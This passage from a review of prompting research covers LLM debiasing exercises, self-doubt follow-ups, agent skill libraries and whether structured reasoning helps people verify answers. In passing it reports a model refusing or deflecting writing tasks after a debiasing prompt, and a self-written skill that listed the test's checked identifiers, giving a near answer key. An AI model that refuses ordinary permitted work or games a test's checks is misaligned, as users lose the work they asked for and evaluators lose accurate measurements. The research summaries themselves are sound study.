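| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Recognise the stereotype, imagine someone who contradicts it, add details about that person |
| Individuation | Attend to the person and not the group, gather details about them, adjust the judgement |
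| Perspective taking | Adopt the person's viewpoint, imagine what they think and feel, use this in the answer |
| Positive contact | Recall a good interaction with someone from the group, describe it, use it to challenge the stereotype |

The researchers tested three ways of using the exercises. They put an exercise in the prompt before the model answered, trained the model on examples of the exercises, or had the model use an exercise to revise its first answer. Revision worked best on its own, and adding training sometimes improved the results further.

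The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on four of the tests. Self-Debias is an earlier prompting method. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative, so the ideal score is 50, which means no preference either way. The BBQ questions used here are about people and can't be answered from the text provided. WinoBias tests whether the model follows gender stereotypes when it links pronouns to jobs.

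| Test (ideal score) | No intervention | Self-Debias | Revision with an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (50) | 65.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| StereoSet (50) | 58.3 | 45.2 | 45.1 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (0) | 7.4 | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| WinoBias (0) | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Revision clearly reduced the measured bias. On the two sentence tests, it overcorrected slightly, so that the model now preferred the less stereotyped sentence more than half the time, and it did no better than Self-Debias. On BBQ, revision did much better than Self-Debias for this model but worse for the two larger models. Putting an exercise and a worked example in the prompt before the answer overcorrected far more, bringing the CrowS-Pairs score to 20.9.

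The five exercises had similar effects, which Raj and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit comes from the psychological approach as a whole. It could also come from what the prompts have in common. Every revision prompt in this format includes a warning that the input may trigger bias, a request for a second answer, and the closing sentence "Remove bias by revising your original response." The researchers did not test that closing sentence without an exercise. The same doubt applies to Ebouky and colleagues' four cognitive tools, which also had similar effects despite being very different.

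Positive contact was among the most effective of the five exercises, but it probably does not work in a language model the way it works in people. People doing the exercise draw on a real meeting with someone, whereas a model has had no such meeting, and the training examples contain invented ones, such as a project led by an admired colleague.

### The cost of correction

Revision did little harm to general reasoning. On three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, the models mostly did as well with the debiasing methods as without them. The main exception was a drop in accuracy on one set when the prompt contained a worked example. Revision also doubled the time per question, from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, because the model answers twice.

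The drawbacks were easier to see when the model wrote freely. Raj and colleagues had Llama complete sentences about people, and a classifier labeled how negatively the text portrayed them. Revision reduced negative completions from 20.9% to 13.1% in sentences about how others regarded a person, but raised them from 0.5% to 7.5% in sentences about people's jobs. The instruction seems to have introduced a problem where there was almost none, much as the warning that lowers every answer does in the anchoring example.

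In another writing test, putting an exercise in the prompt cut the average harm score from 0.96 to 0.08 out of 6. But the model had largely stopped doing the task, and its average score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.90 out of 2. Revision alone caused far fewer refusals but reduced the harm score only to 0.76. With 50 completions per method, small differences could be chance, but the rise in refusals is much too large for that.

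Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether the models process information about people differently or have become better at producing output that scores well on these tests.

### A second look or a second answer

Hills suggests asking the model "Could you be wrong?" after it answers, as a short debiasing prompt. His theory is that the model has information about its likely errors that its answers don't include until it is prompted.

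In one demonstration, ChatGPT-4o had to assign words to Sara or John. It gave Sara "home" and "children" and John "office" and "salary". When asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. In another, it answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented, and recognised that the disorder seemed fictional only after the same follow-up question. In a third, it described the theory that too much choice makes people less satisfied without mentioning the evidence against it, which includes an analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect of almost zero. It acknowledged the controversy after the follow-up question.

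Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results, and got comparable results with models from three other companies. The follow-up question evidently brings out useful information that a user can check. But the examples are selected failures, and Hills gives no accuracy scores. Hills also did not compare the follow-up question with a request to answer again, or ask it after correct answers.

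Correct answers matter because a model that doubts everything will abandon some of them. If p is the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the follow-up fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × f − p × b

Suppose the follow-up corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong. A model that starts at 40% accuracy gains 14 percentage points, while one that starts at 80% loses 2. The more accurate a model already is, the more selective it has to be about which answers it changes. A follow-up that only adds caveats, without changing the answer, does not affect accuracy.

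Lyu and colleagues' results show that having a model criticise and revise its own answer does not reliably improve accuracy while the biasing cue is still in the prompt. Average accuracy rose in only 5 of the 12 combinations of model and field. It rose in all three fields for GPT-4o and fell in all three for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers suggest that the criticism was itself biased, which is plausible because the model wrote it with the same misleading cues in the prompt.

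What the model looks for also seems to matter. In Mei and colleagues' study, reviews improved average calibration only when the model was told to look for flaws, but those reviews could not change the answers.

Researchers could test whether doubt improves the answers themselves by repeating Herzog and Hertwig's experiment with a model. The model would answer each question twice, the second time either from scratch or after considering how its first answer might be wrong, with the same number of tokens in both conditions. The questions should include some without any cue and many that the model gets right the first time.

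## Whether libraries of strategies add method or knowledge

Telling a model to "consider the opposite" gives it a procedure but no new facts. An entry in a strategy library may also supply facts, file formats and even working programs, so any gain could come from the procedure, the added material or both.

### How an entry reaches the model

Libraries differ in who writes the entries and how the relevant ones get into the prompt. Many agents use Agent Skills, a format that Anthropic released in 2025. Each skill is a folder containing written instructions and sometimes programs, templates or reference documents. People usually write the skills. At first the prompt includes only each skill's name and one-line description, and the agent opens the rest if the skill looks useful.

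In other systems, the model writes the library's entries. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system for agents that use websites and repair software. After each task, the model judges whether it succeeded and writes up to three short lessons, from failures as well as successes. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar past task and adds its lessons to the prompt.

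Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, had the model keep one document of notes and revise it as it worked through a series of problems. In the basic version, each problem takes two steps:

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the problem, yᵢ the model's answer and Mᵢ the notes so far. Gen and Cur are the same model, with Gen instructed to solve the problem and Cur to update the notes. Nobody tells the model whether its answer was right, so it may save a bad idea.

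An entry such as "check that you have seen all the results before answering" describes a practice that a capable model has already learned, and so do Self-Discover's reasoning modules. An entry about hedge funds' filings might instead explain how to query the US regulator's database and how the forms are laid out, which are facts a model can't work out by reasoning if it hasn't learned them.

### What expert-written skills add

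In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Agents attempted each task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had written, and a program checked the results. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

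The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than a user should expect on an ordinary task. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the researchers chose skills of much higher quality than most available online.

The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6). SkillsBench suggests that models have already learned more of the relevant procedures in those last two fields. On the task about hedge funds' filings, the success rate rose from 0% without the skill to 68.5% with it.

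Thirteen tasks had lower pass rates with skills than without. The researchers found that some skills led agents to follow complicated procedures when a simpler approach would have worked. But the largest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 attempts per condition on each task, so some of the drops could easily be chance.

Skills also make the prompt longer, and the researchers acknowledge that they still need to compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length. But length alone seems unlikely to explain the gains. The five tasks with the longest skill documents gained 0.7 points on average, while tasks with short or medium-length documents gained about 20.

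A smaller study, *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026), found no significant benefit. It reanalysed an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 hacking challenges three times each. The model succeeded in 77.8% of attempts (35 of 45) with only descriptions of its tools, and in 86.7% (39 of 45) when also given a large set of attack templates and lessons. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −7 to +25 percentage points, a range that includes the average gain in SkillsBench.

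Chacko and colleagues suggest that skills matter less when an agent's tools give fast, precise feedback, because the agent can get the same information from that feedback. This is plausible, but the model already succeeded so often that skills could not have helped much.

### Splitting the gain between documents and tools

SkillsBench cannot show which part of a skill helped, because many of its skills combine instructions with programs. In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) gave agents the instructions and the programs separately. Eight models worked on 660 financial tasks of 12 types, and a program scored each answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores overall and for three types of task.

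| Task | Neither | Documents only | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 types | 0.366 | 0.422 | 0.561 | 0.528 |
| Name a portfolio's main risks | 0.023 | 0.382 | 0.029 | 0.332 |
| Estimate losses in a crisis | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.469 | 0.281 |
| Find the best portfolio within set limits | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.629 | 0.505 |

Documents alone added 0.056 to agents' scores, and tools alone added 0.195. If the two effects added up, agents with both would have scored 0.617, but they scored 0.528, less than with tools alone. Bek and colleagues attribute this partly to a limit of 12 turns per task, since an agent that uses turns for reading has fewer left for calculating. The comparison is also not quite fair to agents with both, because they had to run the tools through an extra step. A technical fault also made 61% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run the tools time out.

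The tools helped most on tasks that require exact calculation, where a model can have a sound plan and still get the arithmetic wrong, as PaLM 2-L did with Self-Discover.

Documents seem to help most with naming risks, but much of that gain came from how the answers were scored. The scoring program accepted only four labels and gave no credit to an agent that described the right risk in other words. The document contained all four labels word for word. When the researchers corrected the scoring, the gain from the full package on this task fell from 0.376 to 0.079, averaged over the six models that ran without serious faults.

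This one type of task makes up 6% of the questions but accounts for nearly 40% of the documents' total gain under the original scoring. Knowing the right labels helps when another program has to read the output, but it does not make an agent better at analysing risk.

### Documents that models write for themselves

A model should be able to write a useful entry for itself if entries mostly remind it of methods it already knows, but not if they mostly supply facts it lacks. SkillsBench tested this in a third condition, using three of the 18 combinations. One copy of the model read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. A fresh copy then attempted the task with those skills.

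| Model and agent software | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Expert-written skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-written skills lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. An earlier version of the benchmark had 84 tasks and fewer combinations. Chacko and colleagues report that its average change was +16.2 points with expert-written skills and −1.3 with self-written ones, and that scores fell on 16 tasks with the expert-written skills. The size of the benefit from expert-written skills was therefore more consistent across versions than the size of the harm from self-written ones.

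The harm may have little to do with the quality of the advice. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini attempts that SkillsBench examined, the agent never mentioned the skills it had written. This could explain why the skills did not help, but not why agents did worse than with no skills. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes interfered with the task. In one case, the first copy produced and checked a correct file but saved it only in a temporary folder, because it had been told not to solve the task. The attempt ended before the second copy had produced anything.

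When agents did use their own skills, a wrong guess could spoil the result. One task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The agent stated in its skill that the measurements were in millimetres and included a program to convert them, which made the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert had warned against this assumption in the expert-written skill. The guess was plausible, and the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept answers based on millimetres. The expert had supplied a fact about the file that the model could not reliably work out.

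The clearest success for a self-written skill also came from knowledge rather than method. While writing a skill for repairing a web page, Claude inspected the page and listed the faulty components and the exact identifiers that the test would check, which gave the second copy of Claude something close to an answer key.

Bek and colleagues found a smaller effect in their financial tasks. In the main experiment, self-written documents raised the average score by only 0.005, which could be chance. In a follow-up with four models, they removed a limit on how much of each document the agent could read. Self-written documents then raised scores by 0.039 compared with no documents, and human-written ones raised scores by a further 0.066.

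The 0.039 is a rough estimate of what a model gains from setting out what it already knows. It may overstate the value of a method, because writing the documents also gives the model more time on the problem, and in the main experiment this raised the typical number of tokens per task from about 20,000 to 40,000. The human authors had a different advantage because they had also built the benchmark, so they knew what data the agents would receive and what form the answers should take.

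Model-written skills compared better with human-written ones in a study where the human authors had less inside knowledge. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models workplace tasks to answer in a single reply, without tools. The human-written skills came from public sources, and the model-written ones often worked better. Neither set helped much, with a reported average gain of 2.8 points. That figure uses the better set for each model, so it overstates the benefit to someone who had to choose in advance.

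### Lessons from past attempts

A model that has attempted similar tasks can write down what it learned from them. In ReasoningBank, these notes helped all three models on a set of 684 tasks that involved using websites.

| Model | No memory | Records of past attempts | Saved workflows | Short lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
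| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

Comparing the lessons with other kinds of memory is more informative than comparing them with no memory. The prompt containing the lessons also told the agent to discuss at each step whether to use them, and that instruction could have helped by itself. Ouyang and colleagues gave the other memory systems the same way of finding and adding entries, so the lessons' advantage over those systems probably comes from what the lessons contained.

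Lessons from four past tasks helped less than lessons from one. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 49.7% with lessons from the most similar past task, and 44.4% with lessons from the four most similar. If the extra text itself caused the improvement, four sets of lessons should have helped at least as much as one. With 187 tasks, the drop of about 5 points could be partly chance.

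The lessons were meant to be general, and the model was told not to mention particular websites in them. But the tasks repeatedly used the same few sites, so a lesson about using filters or checking every page of results might work mainly because it suits those sites. All three models also improved on tasks that each involved several sites, which Ouyang and colleagues take as evidence that the lessons apply more widely. However, there were only 29 such tasks, and each model succeeded on just one or two more of them.

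Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolBench*, tested more directly whether lessons carry over. They wrote 30 groups of six tasks, and the tasks in each group shared an underlying procedure. Agents practised on three tasks in each group, received feedback and wrote or revised skills. They then had to use the finished skills on the other three, which changed the context, included a tempting shortcut or required several skills at once.

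Compared with using no skills, the skills that agents wrote raised their success rate by an average of 4.0 points when they repeated the practice tasks, but lowered it by 2.6 points on the new tasks. Fixed human-written skills also lowered success on the new tasks, by 2.44 points, although the researchers had deliberately left gaps in them for the agents to fill. A general method should have helped with both sets of tasks, so the results suggest that the agents mostly wrote down fixes for the problems they had just seen.

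Summaries of the practice attempts worked better than skills. Agents given the summaries succeeded on 37.6% of the new tasks, compared with 34.7% for agents with no record of their practice. Lei and colleagues think that turning an attempt into a skill discards useful details. The result seems to contradict ReasoningBank, where short lessons worked better than records of past attempts. One possible reason is that the records in ReasoningBank covered only attempts the model judged successful, while the lessons also drew on failures. Another may be that the new tasks in SkillEvolBench were designed to differ from the practice tasks.

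Belikova and colleagues found that even a skill for handling PDF files could become too specialised. Revising it after tasks from one job improved results on similar tasks, by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists, but lowered results on the other job's tasks by between 4.8 and 7.5 points. Project managers tend to need summaries from PDFs, while data scientists need the data, which may explain the losses.

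### Empty notes and a saved program

Suzgun and colleagues included a control that most of these studies lack. It used the same instructions as Dynamic Cheatsheet, including problem-solving advice and permission to write and run Python code, but the notes always stayed empty. The table compares this control with a plain prompt and with the better of the two versions that kept notes.

| Model and test | Plain prompt | Empty notes | With notes |
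|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2020–2024 | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o, AIME 2020–2024 | 9.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 10.0% | 19.0% | 99.0% |

On the 30 problems from 2024, Claude achieved half of its gain without any notes. On the larger set of 133 problems, Claude achieved about 70% of its gain without notes, and GPT-4o achieved nearly all of its gain without them. Adding Claude's own answers to similar past problems to the prompt, without turning them into advice, brought its score on the larger set to 39.1%, almost as high as with the edited notes.

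GPT-4o's huge gain on the Game of 24 came from a Python program it wrote and saved in its notes, not from a strategy for thinking about the game. The program tried every combination of the four numbers, and GPT-4o reused it on later puzzles. Claude never saved such a program and improved only from 12% to 14%. Early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1 showed little or no consistent improvement with the system on the researchers' tests.

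### When the name of a method is information

The distinction between method and knowledge is less clear when an entry names a specialised method. In one SkillsBench task, agents had to use records of river flow to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted an unsuitable statistical distribution, and 1.9% of attempts passed. The expert-written skill specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose, and 68.5% of attempts with the skill passed.

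Models of this size have very probably read about that distribution. The skill may therefore have worked partly by prompting them to use knowledge they already had, as the first view of named methods predicts. But it also supplied the exact function calls and explained how to interpret the parameters. Specifying the distribution added information too, because an agent cannot deduce from river data alone which of several reasonable methods a government agency has adopted.

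"Start from the base rate" is much less informative, because the model still has to supply the rate. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiments, that instruction did no better than a plain request to reason step by step. For the question about X, a library entry that gave the actual bankruptcy rate among large private technology companies would add knowledge. If forecasts improved, the figure might be the reason, and a researcher could check by giving the model the figure without the advice to start from it.

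## Whether named methods make answers easier to check

Another advantage of a bankruptcy rate over general advice is that a reader can look it up. If naming a method makes wrong answers easier to catch, it could be worth doing even if accuracy stays the same.

People check a model's reasoning either to find mistakes in the written argument, such as a wrong figure or a conclusion that does not follow, or to learn what led the model to its answer. A teacher marking a solution only needs to find the mistakes. An employer checking whether a model rejected an applicant because of their age needs to learn what led to the rejection, because the model could have based it on age and still written a flawless argument that never mentions age.

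A fixed structure can help readers find mistakes because they know which parts to expect and can see when one is missing, such as the starting probability in a Bayesian answer. But readers who see a familiar method's steps in the right order may also assume that the model used them to reach its answer.

### The same reasoning in four layouts

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether layout alone helps people find mistakes in solutions to school-level math problems. Most of the solutions had a deliberate error in one step. Each of 125 people reviewed ten solutions in one of four formats, decided whether each was right, and pointed out the faulty step if it was not.

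| Format | Error detection rate | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in separate steps, with key figures in colour | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

All four formats presented the same reasoning, so people found more errors because of the presentation. The three better formats also put a summary of the problem's figures next to the solution, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers took the solutions from a collection in which 450 had errors and only 50 did not, so the results are weak evidence about whether a format also makes people reject sound reasoning.

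This suggests that named methods with clear stages might also make answers easier to check, although none of the formats was a named method. Another option is to have a program divide the model's ordinary reasoning into labelled steps after the model has written it. The user then gets a clear layout without asking the model to reason in a particular way.

### Diagnostic methods for doctors

In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 imitate four named methods that doctors use to work through a diagnosis. The models answered questions from the US medical licensing exam with the multiple-choice options removed. Each prompt included the same two example cases, with the reasoning written in the style the prompt asked for. Two doctors graded each answer.

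| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive (match symptoms to diseases) | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic (work out what is happening in the body) | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Bayesian | 42% | 72% |

The researchers expected the clinical methods to do better than ordinary chain of thought. The analytic and differential prompts did significantly worse with GPT-3.5, and none of the differences was significant with GPT-4. On about 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 got 34% right with differential diagnosis and 38% with ordinary chain of thought.

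Savage and colleagues still thought the clinical formats were useful, because a doctor could use the reasoning to judge whether to trust the answer. To test this, two doctors looked for errors in 100 of GPT-4's differential diagnoses without seeing the question or the correct answer. They found false statements in 65% of the explanations for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers.

Bayes' theorem shows how useful this would be. If 78% of the answers are right, as in the full test, then

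P(wrong answer | error found) = (0.22 × 0.65) ÷ (0.22 × 0.65 + 0.78 × 0.18) ≈ 50%

If the doctor reads the explanation and finds no error, the chance that the answer is wrong falls to about 11%, so reading it is informative but still misses some wrong answers.

However, the doctors did not review ordinary chain-of-thought explanations. Those might have revealed just as much, so the result doesn't show that the clinical format helped. Savage and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4 may have reached its diagnosis in some other way and then explained it in the requested format.

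Their Bayesian prompt contains a mistake that a reader can spot by following the explicit figures. One of its example cases is a man with possible Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack. The reasoning raises the probability of Dressler syndrome from 0.01% to 5% and then 10%. The last step gives a 55% probability of a heart attack, which is a different diagnosis, but concludes that the man has Dressler syndrome. GPT-4 got its lowest score with this prompt.

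A later study of radiology quiz cases, *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, reports that a structured prompt did improve diagnoses. This finding concerns the model's accuracy, not whether doctors could catch its mistakes.

### What radiologists did with the advice

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis listing five possibilities with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

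| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

Only the step-by-step format made the radiologists significantly more accurate than they were without AI. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation for the wrong diagnosis was itself correct. Length is unlikely to explain the difference between the two detailed formats, since the differential diagnoses averaged 209 words and the step-by-step arguments averaged 189.

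The list of five diagnoses, modelled on doctors' own method of differential diagnosis, helped the radiologists less than a plain explanation did. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of other diagnoses. A differential diagnosis may help the person writing it to think carefully, yet be a poor way to present advice. GPT-4's list included the right diagnosis for 80% of the patients but had it first for only 65%, so in three cases the radiologists could have found it lower on the list.

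The accuracy of GPT-4's advice also differed between formats, which makes them harder to compare. The researchers therefore also analysed only the patients for whom GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists then scored 94.0% with the step-by-step format and 95.8% with differential diagnosis, so the step-by-step format no longer had an advantage. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this leaves out the patients for whom the advice mattered most. In another analysis, which kept all the patients and adjusted for whether the advice was right, radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format.

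The figures for following wrong advice also come from few cases. GPT-4 was wrong about four patients in the step-by-step format and seven in the differential format, and some of those seven errors may have been more convincing regardless of format.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so its advice would have helped them more if they had always accepted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result from a trial with 50 doctors. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why, but the doctors may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A format that makes people more critical can therefore lower their accuracy if the model is usually right and they cannot tell when it is wrong.

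### The lawyers' format

Lawyers have their own standard structure, IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). As described in *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal reasoning tests for language models, a lawyer identifies the legal question, finds the relevant rule, applies it to the facts and states the outcome. In one of its examples, the outcome is that a company called BusinessMart has its principal place of business in California.

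Each step calls for a different check. A reader can look up how the law defines a principal place of business, then compare the definition with the facts about BusinessMart. If the model has misstated the rule, the reader can find the mistake without evaluating the rest of the argument. This is a good reason to want the format. *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios* (2023) similarly argues that lawyers can better understand a conclusion when the model shows its reasoning and the rules behind it.

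Most of the tests measure whether answers are correct, not whether they are easier to check. In that study, ChatGPT's average F1 score on legal questions was 0.49 without a professional's analysis to work from. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed answers and false ones. *Automating IRAC Analysis in Malaysian Contract Law using a Semi-Structured Knowledge Base* (2024) gave models the issues and rules before they wrote the application, which improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's result by 18.9%. But the prompts supplied legal content as well as a structure, so the gain may come from the content, as it often did with strategy libraries. GPT-3.5 Turbo also graded the answers, although its grades agreed well with people's.

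*Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompts based on IRAC helped models judge whether a legal conclusion follows from a text. None of these results shows whether lawyers catch more of a model's mistakes when it uses IRAC. Researchers could test this by giving lawyers the same flawed analysis with and without the four headings. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison with mathematics.

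### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A clear explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether deliberately difficult claims based on Wikipedia were true. Some people saw only the claim, some also saw relevant Wikipedia passages, and some saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which judged about 78% of the claims correctly.

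| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People had nearly the same accuracy overall with explanations as with passages, and they took about 1 minute per claim with explanations compared with 2.5 with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, and many said an explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages.

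Whether explanations are better than passages depends on how often the model is right. If a is the share of correct explanations, then

advantage of explanations = a × (0.87 − 0.79) − (1 − a) × (0.54 − 0.35)

This is zero when a is about 70%. A more accurate model would make explanations the better choice on average if people trusted it to the same degree, but its remaining mistakes would be no easier to catch. Models' failed reasoning is almost as coherent as their successful reasoning, so people can't expect bad reasoning to sound confused.

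Si and colleagues then tried something close to "consider the opposite". They had ChatGPT write one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, and showed people both. This made people rely less on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate overall than with the Wikipedia passages.

The arguments for the wrong side could be very weak. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. To argue that it was false, ChatGPT counted proposed missions as visits and wrote that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. A reader who also sees the supporting argument can easily tell which is better, but someone who asked only for reasons against the claim would have nothing to compare them with.

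### Placebo explanations

An explanation may also make readers more confident just by being there. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with a placebo in *Quality Without Usefulness*. A forecasting program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and language models wrote explanations of its predictions. Judges estimated how far off each prediction was by choosing one of four ranges. They saw either no explanation, the real one, or a placebo that explained the prediction for a different week.

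The judges were right 47.9% of the time with real explanations, 45.8% with placebos and 45.0% with no explanation, differences small enough to be chance. The judges' average confidence, on a 1-to-5 scale, was 3.95 with real explanations, 3.90 with placebos and 3.81 with no explanation, although the increase with placebos fell just short of statistical significance.

The judges in this experiment were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the result is not direct evidence about people. The task was also poorly suited to showing a benefit. The correct range was 5–15% for 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always chose it would have scored 48.3%, slightly more than the judges scored with real explanations. The judges already had the figures that the explanations described. A person who finds those figures hard to read might gain more from an explanation.

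In a further experiment, Lukassen and colleagues altered the program's inputs so that past electricity use looked too low for winter and too high for summer, which made its predictions unreliable. The judges recognised 30% of these predictions as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one. The explanations described the program's calculations accurately but didn't point out that the inputs made no sense. A Bayesian answer could mislead readers in the same way if it updated correctly from an absurd starting figure without flagging the problem.

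Lukassen and colleagues cite studies in which people found placebo explanations as satisfying as useful ones, and others in which explanations made people accept more wrong recommendations without improving their results. Satisfaction with an explanation is therefore a poor measure of whether it helps people check an answer. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment also found the formats about equally helpful, despite the differences in their accuracy.

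In the experiments on named methods, models were slightly more confident in wrong answers when they had followed the requested method, which is another reason not to rely on their confidence.

### A base rate and a premortem

How much of an answer a reader can check depends on what the method requires the model to state. Suppose a city asks a model whether its new tram line will open on schedule, and the model gives one of two answers.

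When prompted to start from base rates, the model writes that 12 of the 40 tram lines in a national audit opened on time, which is 30%. It then raises its forecast to 40% because the city has already bought all the land it needs.

In a premortem, the model describes a scenario in which the tram line opened a year late because workers found unmapped water pipes, the tram manufacturer fell behind, and the council changed the route. It then estimates a 40% chance that the line will open on time.

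A reader can look up the audit and count the lines. Suppose that only 6 of the 40 opened on time, so that the base rate is 15%. The model had raised the odds from 30 to 70 to 40 to 60, which multiplies them by about 1.56. If the reader accepts that adjustment, the corrected odds are

(0.15 ÷ 0.85) × 1.56 ≈ 0.275

and the forecast should be about 22%. The reader has found the mistake and corrected it without having to start again.

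The premortem gives the user nothing similar to look up, because its three events are imaginary. All three would be equally plausible whether the forecast were 20% or 70%. The premortem may still be more useful for planning, since the city could survey the pipes before work begins. The user could make the forecast checkable by asking how often each problem has delayed other lines, but that would be adding base rates.

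A base rate helps only if someone looks it up, and a model can invent a precise figure that reassures readers who don't. The model also chose which projects to count. If the new line extends an existing network, and 9 of the 12 extensions in the audit opened on time, the base rate could just as well be 75%. A reader who only confirms that 12 out of 40 is correct would miss this, so it helps to ask the model what other groups of similar projects it could have used.

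Even if the base rate is correct, the model may have settled on 40% first and then chosen a base rate to fit it.

### Guessing what the model relied on

People seem to be very bad at telling from the text which steps a model relied on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B on easy math problems, then had the model regenerate a later sentence to see whether its meaning changed.

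They then showed 80 people the original reasoning and asked which of four earlier sentences would change the later one if removed. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their education and experience with AI made no difference. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and not on the one that gives the distance, which would be the obvious guess. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model started to write about what it should find first.

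The distance may still have affected the model's answer, because the model could read it in the question after the researchers removed the sentence. Removing a sentence may also change what the model writes next without changing its calculation. The experiment therefore shows only that people cannot predict how the text will continue, not that they don't know why the model gave its answer. Levy and colleagues did not test named methods. A familiar method might improve people's guesses if the model follows it, but if the model doesn't, the method gives them a ready-made, mistaken explanation.

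### When training penalises what a model writes

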